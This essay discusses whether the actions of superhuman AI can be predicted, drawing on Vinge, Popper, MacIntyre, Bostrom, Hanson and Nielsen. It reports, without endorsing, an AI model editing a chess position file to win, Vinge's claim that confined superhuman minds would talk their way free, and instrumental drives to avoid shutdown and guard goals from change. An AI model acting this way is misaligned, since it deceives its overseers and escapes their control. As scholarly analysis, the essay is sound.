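The word "unpredictable" covers three different situations. You may not know something you could find out, such as which card is on top of a shuffled pack. You may be unable to find out, as with the year in which a radium atom will decay. According to standard quantum physics, no measurement would reveal the year, but a physicist can still list the possibilities and give each one a probability, and the atom has an even chance of decaying within about 1,600 years. Or you may be unable even to describe the possibilities. A Roman engineer could not have ranked the likely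 causes of power cuts in 2026, because he had no concept of electric power. People can insure against an event without foreseeing when it will happen, but this is hard if nobody can describe the event.

A person may be able to imagine everything a greater mind might do in one setting but not in another. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of a beginner playing a strong chess program. The beginner can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but he can in the wider world, because he knows it won't reach out and knock the board over.

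### A wall across the future

Vinge encountered this problem as a novelist. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology might do, and Vinge reports that more and more of them "felt an opaque wall across the future". These writers could once place godlike minds millions of years away, but by 1993 careful extrapolation led to such minds within decades. Even an empire of a few planets seemed to belong to the future they could not foresee.

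Portraying a greater mind is partly a problem of craft. By a rule known as Vinge's Law, a fictional character can't be smarter than the author. Authors can get around this because they can spend a month on a deduction that takes a detective a minute, and they know from the start who the murderer is. These methods work for a character who thinks faster or knows more than the author, but not for one whose ideas the author could never have had.

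Vinge says he has only analogies for what would happen a month or two after superhuman machines appeared, and he offers the rise of humankind as one. Nothing in the lives of other apes could have prepared them for farms or stock exchanges, and they could not even have wondered about them. If superhuman minds relate to people as people relate to other apes, people can't wonder about the right things either.

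This argument assumes that a greater mind would be to people as people are to apes. Those who think that people are universal explainers reject that assumption, because people can form theories about the future and apes can't. Even if the analogy holds, it leaves some room for prediction. One of the changes that mattered most to apes was the loss of forests that people cut down, and forests are something apes know well. Some of a greater mind's most important effects on people may also involve things they already understand.

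Vinge does give one example of concepts that might fail, our ideas of good and evil. He thinks the new era would be too different to fit them, because they assume separate, unchanging minds that exchange little information. If someone copied a murderer's mind and merged the copy with an innocent mind, it would be unclear whom a court should punish. But we can understand that question, so the example shows that our concepts would work badly after such a change, not that we couldn't think about it.

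In the same essay, Vinge makes several predictions about what would follow the Singularity. He considers human extinction possible and expects machines of roughly human intelligence to survive in lowly jobs. He also argues that people could not keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asks readers to imagine being confined to a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. Vinge has little doubt that, over some years of their own time, the captives would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free, though he doesn't know what the advice would be.

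### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper had argued long before, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), that nobody can predict the course of history. He was attacking Marxists and others who believed they had found its laws, and his argument has nothing to do with machines:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how knowledge will grow.
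3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.

Popper bases the claim about knowledge on the argument that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow" (quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*). For example, someone in 1957 who had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work would already have made the discovery.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and don't know now, then nobody knows it now, but it doesn't follow that there will be any. By the same reasoning, a professor could tell his students that they are bound to fail some exam questions, because they can't answer questions whose answers they don't know.

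The objection is fair, and it makes Popper's conclusion less certain, because the conclusion then rests on the historical record and not on logic alone. But the conclusion is still very likely. Mises Wire accepts that people have constantly discovered things nobody anticipated and will probably continue to.

Popper also argued, more technically, that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. To know next year's results now, it would have to produce them now, and they would no longer be next year's. This limit applies only to predicting oneself. A much faster mind might work out what human scientists will discover next, but it could not foresee its own discoveries any more than they can foresee theirs. Popper's argument therefore does not set greater minds apart from human ones, which already faced the same limit in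 1957.

### Inventing the wheel by predicting it

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre attended Popper's lectures as a student, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*. He gave the argument its most memorable form in *After Virtue* (1981), where someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. It runs roughly like this:

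1. To predict the invention in full, she has to say what a wheel is.
2. So she has to describe a round object that turns on an axle, and what people could do with it.
3. Anyone who can describe this already has the idea of the wheel.
4. Having the idea is the essential part of inventing it.
5. So she has just invented the wheel, and nobody else can be the first to do so.

MacIntyre meant this to apply to radically new concepts, not to improved versions of familiar things. He also allowed that historians might explain afterwards why someone thought of such a concept when they did.

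The words "in full" greatly limit the argument. The same woman could predict that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy stones. She might even get the decade right, if many people were working on the problem and making progress. Mises Wire mentions that some people foresaw television at the beginning of the twentieth century, although they didn't know how to build it. Popper accepted that his argument still allowed many social predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under given conditions.

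Sometimes people can even work out the effects of a discovery exactly before it is made. After Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859, mathematicians proved hundreds of results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", so they knew what would follow from a proof long before anyone had any idea what the proof would be. When AI helped to produce a computer-checked proof in November 2026, those results became theorems all at once.

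They could do this because Riemann had already stated the hypothesis. People can predict a discovery without making it if they can describe the problem it will solve, such as moving heavy stones. It is much harder when the discovery creates the problem, as with the need for a better gearbox, which nobody had in the Stone Age. Effects also become harder to foresee once they depend on further inventions. The woman might have predicted carts of some kind, but to predict clockwork she would have had to invent gears as well.

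Popper and MacIntyre rule out predicting the content of a new idea, but not predicting that one will come, roughly when, or some of its effects. This limit applies to Archimedes as much as to any machine, so something else is needed to make superhuman minds a special case.

Speed may be one reason a greater mind would be hard to predict. Suppose that, at the human pace of discovery, forecasters can see about twenty years ahead before new ideas make their forecasts wrong. If discovery ran a hundred times as fast, they could see only about ten weeks ahead. The future would seem much harder to predict, even if no idea were harder to understand.

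Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, thought his real disagreement with Vinge was about the speed of change. Most thoughtful people, he wrote, would agree that it is hard to imagine what our descendants could become over a billion years, but Vinge made the radical claim that such changes could happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Vinge reasoned that faster machines could run through possibilities faster. Hanson pointed out that progress had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed.

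MacIntyre described another obstacle, which comes from decisions rather than inventions. A woman who hasn't yet made up her mind can't predict what she will decide. Someone watching her might, but not if he is going to influence her, because he would first have to predict his own actions. Competition makes prediction harder still. *The Sources of Unpredictability in Human Affairs* (2021) describes a 1972 lecture in which MacIntyre discussed the Battle of Gettysburg, where each side's best plan depended on the other's. People who might switch off a machine, bargain with it or give it more power face the same problem, because to predict what it will do, they would have to know how they are going to respond to it.

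### Knowing who will win

The usual argument that greater minds are a special case comes from chess, and Yudkowsky uses it to state the strong claim of the event-horizon school. Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Suppose you could always tell which move Deep Blue would make next.
2. Then you could play anyone in the world by making that move each time.
3. So you would play as well as Deep Blue.
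4. You don't play as well as Deep Blue, so you can't always tell which move it will make.

In 2020 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy generalised this to any agent smarter than its observer. He concluded that people could not consistently predict such an agent's actions even if they knew its final goals.

The argument is sound, but it concerns predicting *every* move. Even a beginner can predict some moves, for example when there is only one way out of check. A beginner with a 50% chance of guessing each move in a forty-move game would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of guessing all forty, and a few wrong guesses are enough to lose.

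People can predict the result of a game much better than the moves. Under the Elo formula, a program rated 800 points above its opponent has 100 to 1 odds of winning, leaving draws aside, so you can be 99 percent sure it will win without being able to predict any of its moves. Arbital, a site that explained ideas in mathematics and AI, calls this combination "Vingean uncertainty" in an article of that name. As a program becomes more intelligent, we grow less confident about exactly what it will do and more confident about the outcome. The article adds that this contradicts the view that we can know nothing about minds smarter than our own.

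Vingean uncertainty differs from uncertainty about a random process. Suppose you think Deep Blue has a 50 percent chance of moving its queen, 30 percent of moving a rook and 20 percent of moving a pawn. In a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky pointed out that these percentages might be accurate over many games, yet a player who rolled dice with exactly those chances would soon lose to Deep Blue. The percentages leave out the most useful thing you know about Deep Blue, which is that it moves its queen when that is a good move.

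Deep Blue's programmers, for example, could not have played its games for it, but they knew which kinds of chess position it would steer towards, because they had built those preferences in. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends the point to any agent that designs a smarter successor. The agent has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will perceive, think or do. Every machine in Good's series would face this problem with the next one. If greater minds were completely unpredictable, those machines, like human designers, would have no idea what their successors would do.

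### What the chess example needs

Chess is unusually kind to forecasters, because they know what the program is trying to achieve. Suppose instead that there is a 70 percent chance that a program is trying to win and a 30 percent chance that it is trying to lose, as in a popular variant of the game. If it gets the result it wants 99 percent of the time, the chance that it wins is

0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.696

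or about 70 percent. If the program improves until it gets its way 99.99 percent of the time, the chance is still 70 percent. Greater skill makes the outcome easier to predict only for someone who knows the goal. Otherwise the forecast can be no better than the guess about what the program wants.

Forecasters also need to know the rules. In 2025 Palisade Research asked language models to beat a much stronger chess program. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes edited the file that stored the position to give itself a winning one. Anyone who assumed that it would stick to legal moves would have predicted a loss. Yudkowsky's beginner relied on what he knew about ordinary chess programs when he ruled out his opponent knocking the board over.

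Even when the goal and rules are known, you can't predict which of two players will beat the other just from knowing that both are much stronger than you. A 50-point Elo advantage gives the stronger player only a 57 percent chance. If several superhuman machines had different goals, people might correctly believe that each could easily outplay them, yet have little idea whose plans would succeed.

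Chess also has a result that everyone can describe. Arbital's contrasting example is a giant alien machine that seems very well designed. We might infer that its makers were superhumanly intelligent even if we did not know what it was for. We would then know something about a greater mind, but not what the machine would do when switched on. If its purpose involved a concept that people lacked, we might watch the machine achieve that purpose without realising it.

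### Bostrom's reply

In the 1998 discussion that Hanson organised, Bostrom gave the fullest reply to the claim he called Unpredictability. He thought it unfortunate that some people had made the claim part of the definition of the singularity, because it tended to create a mental block. He also emphasised how strong the claim is, since it means not only that we know little about the world after superintelligence but that nobody can know more. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make things go well, because they could not anticipate the results of any of their actions.

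That would be an unwelcome consequence. It shows that hardly anyone really believes Unpredictability, though not that Unpredictability is false. Vinge himself hoped that people could "establish initial conditions" that would make the outcome less harmful, but he admitted that the right nudge might not be clear.

Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* defends a weaker position. It holds that nobody can say what ideas and intentions superintelligent beings will have, but that we can still expect profound changes and should act before matters are out of our hands. It compares the situation to a terrorist who has connected a nuclear bomb to a trigger. The comparison is persuasive because everyone knows that a nuclear explosion would be bad. Someone who could not tell whether superintelligence would be good or bad would have as much reason to hurry it along as to hold it back. The case for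 urgency therefore depends on predicting, at least in general terms, whether superintelligence would be good or bad.

Bostrom then gave examples of what people might predict. Physics sets limits that no amount of intelligence removes. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, it would take about 200,000 years to cross our galaxy. Here he directly disagreed with Vinge, who had suggested that we see no alien civilisations because they have become too strange for us to interact with.

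He also thought that economics would apply if there were several independent, competing agents, though he suspected there might not be. Competitors that waste resources tend to lose them to others, whatever they want the resources for, so economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable.

Bostrom's most ambitious argument was that, to predict the distant future, it might be enough to work out what values the builders of a superintelligence will have. People will build the superintelligence, or perhaps become it, so they should be able to influence what it values. It could then use its advanced technology to make the world fit those values. He did not expect it to abandon them once it became clever enough, since the tendency to look for a worthier purpose is at most a fact about human psychology. A superintelligence's only goal might be to turn the universe into as many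 park benches as possible, though it is hard to see why anyone would build one with that goal.

He called a version of this the track hypothesis. Perhaps only a few sets of values are likely to be influential when the first superintelligence appears. Each set would put history on a track to a different final state, the arrangement of matter that best satisfies those values, and history would stay on that track to the end. Forecasters could then list the tracks, even if they could not tell which one history would take.

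Bostrom argued that someone might know that a superintelligence wanted as much pleasure as possible and still be unable to calculate what the universe would have to look like to achieve that. Even someone who could calculate this might have no idea what it would be like to live there. In that sense, he wrote, superhuman minds could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but we could still make useful predictions about them.

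A third gap now looks more serious. The argument assumes, as Bostrom acknowledged, that the builders will not make a serious mistake, but developers today can't reliably check what values a model has learned. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky expected at the time that superintelligent minds would be better than people at working out what is ultimately good, and more likely to act on it. If so, the builders' values would not tell us much about the outcome. This disagreement suggests how widely informed people's guesses about values can differ. As in the chess calculation, a forecaster who can't choose between the two views gets no help from knowing that the machine will be very good at achieving its goals.

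### Fog instead of a wall

Hanson objected to Vinge's comparison between people and goldfish. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem unable to understand anything abstract, not because we are a certain distance above them. A creature with general language can follow an explanation of almost anything, given enough detail, and a group can often keep track of something too complicated for one person. Hanson saw the future as "a fog of possibilities" that thickens the further ahead we look, as it always has, rather than as a wall. He pointed out that Vinge had invented some convincingly strange minds for his own novels, and asked him to stop calling the future unknowable, because Vinge's fans were using the word to silence anyone who tried to analyse it.

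The physicist Michael Nielsen asked what people mean by predicting something. To predict is to give some possibilities a higher probability than others. Before the American election of 1996, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it would have been silly to call the result unpredictable. Ruling things out is also prediction, and people can get better at it. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state, so even a superintelligence could not build one. The proof required only facts about quantum mechanics that had been available since the 1920s.

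Nielsen was less confident about society. He wasn't sure anyone could say much about politics or economics after superintelligence, since forecasts about the existing world were already poor. This is a large concession, because most people care more about how they will live than about which quantum devices are impossible. If, as More expected, a superintelligence had to work with slower people and organisations, economics would still be some guide, but only for as long as the superintelligence needed them.

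Hal Finney, a programmer who joined the mailing-list debate that followed, came closest to answering the argument from animals on its own terms. Insects don't understand people, he wrote, but they don't understand anything else either. He thought it fairer to ask whether their simple models of the world work as well for people as for other things, and often they do. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, and lice and cockroaches thrive around people. Perhaps people could likewise predict the few things about superhuman minds that matter to them.

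Finney's examples are all survivors, though. The dodo also had a model of large animals, and it worked well for a very long time on Mauritius, an island without predators. Dutch sailors arrived in 1598, and the dodo was extinct within about a century. Its model failed because nothing in its experience could have warned it that humans were dangerous.

Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a mind at the human level could understand higher ones, at least in a general way. He kept his intuition that higher minds would be unknowable, but said that a more level-headed picture seemed increasingly plausible to him. In this picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is not much deeper than a person. It makes decisions using the results of an enormous amount of unconscious work, as people do when they rely on intuition. Such a mind might seem quite ordinary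 in conversation, but it couldn't tell you where its best ideas came from, just as a chess master can't explain why a move feels right.

Others proposed "horizon" as a better word than "singularity", because people who improve their own minds would keep seeing further and never reach the point where understanding stops. Vinge agreed that it might seem that way to them, but he doubted that they would still be the same people. He compared them to a four-celled embryo that grows into a child. The child in a way contains the embryo, but it would be odd to say that the embryo understands arithmetic because the child does.

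Vinge also recalled once saying, or having one of his characters say, that after the singularity people might be able to achieve any goal they could state and objectively measure. He accepted Nielsen's examples of clear goals that would remain out of reach, such as sending signals faster than light. With that correction, his remark applies Vingean uncertainty to the whole future, since he predicts results without knowing the methods, and only for goals that people can state. He thought speculating about superhuman minds was fun, and that it would be "a matter of life and death" if such minds arrived gradually.

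### Predicting a mind whose aims are unknown

The chess example works only when forecasters know the goal, so later writers have looked for things that a superintelligence would do whatever its goal was. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom listed three ways of predicting its motives. If its designers succeeded in giving it a particular goal, people can predict that it will pursue that goal. If someone made it by copying a human brain, it may have inherited that person's motives. And even if people don't know its goal, they can predict some of the means it would use, since many different goals call for the same ones. A machine whose goal is to make park benches and a machine whose goal is to prove theorems can both do more if they have more resources and nobody switches them off.

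In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the reasoning about means by imagining a superintelligence with random desires. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance, protect its desires from change and prefer choices that gave it more choices later. He did not find a tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, which include improving its own intelligence and acquiring resources. An actual machine's desires would not be random, so this doesn't settle what it would do, but it suggests that forecasters can predict less from rationality alone than Bostrom had hoped.

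The tendencies that remain are rather like the beginner's chess advice to bring out your pieces early and control the centre of the board. A novice who knows that strong players follow this advice can predict something about a strong opponent's opening, but not how that opponent will beat him.
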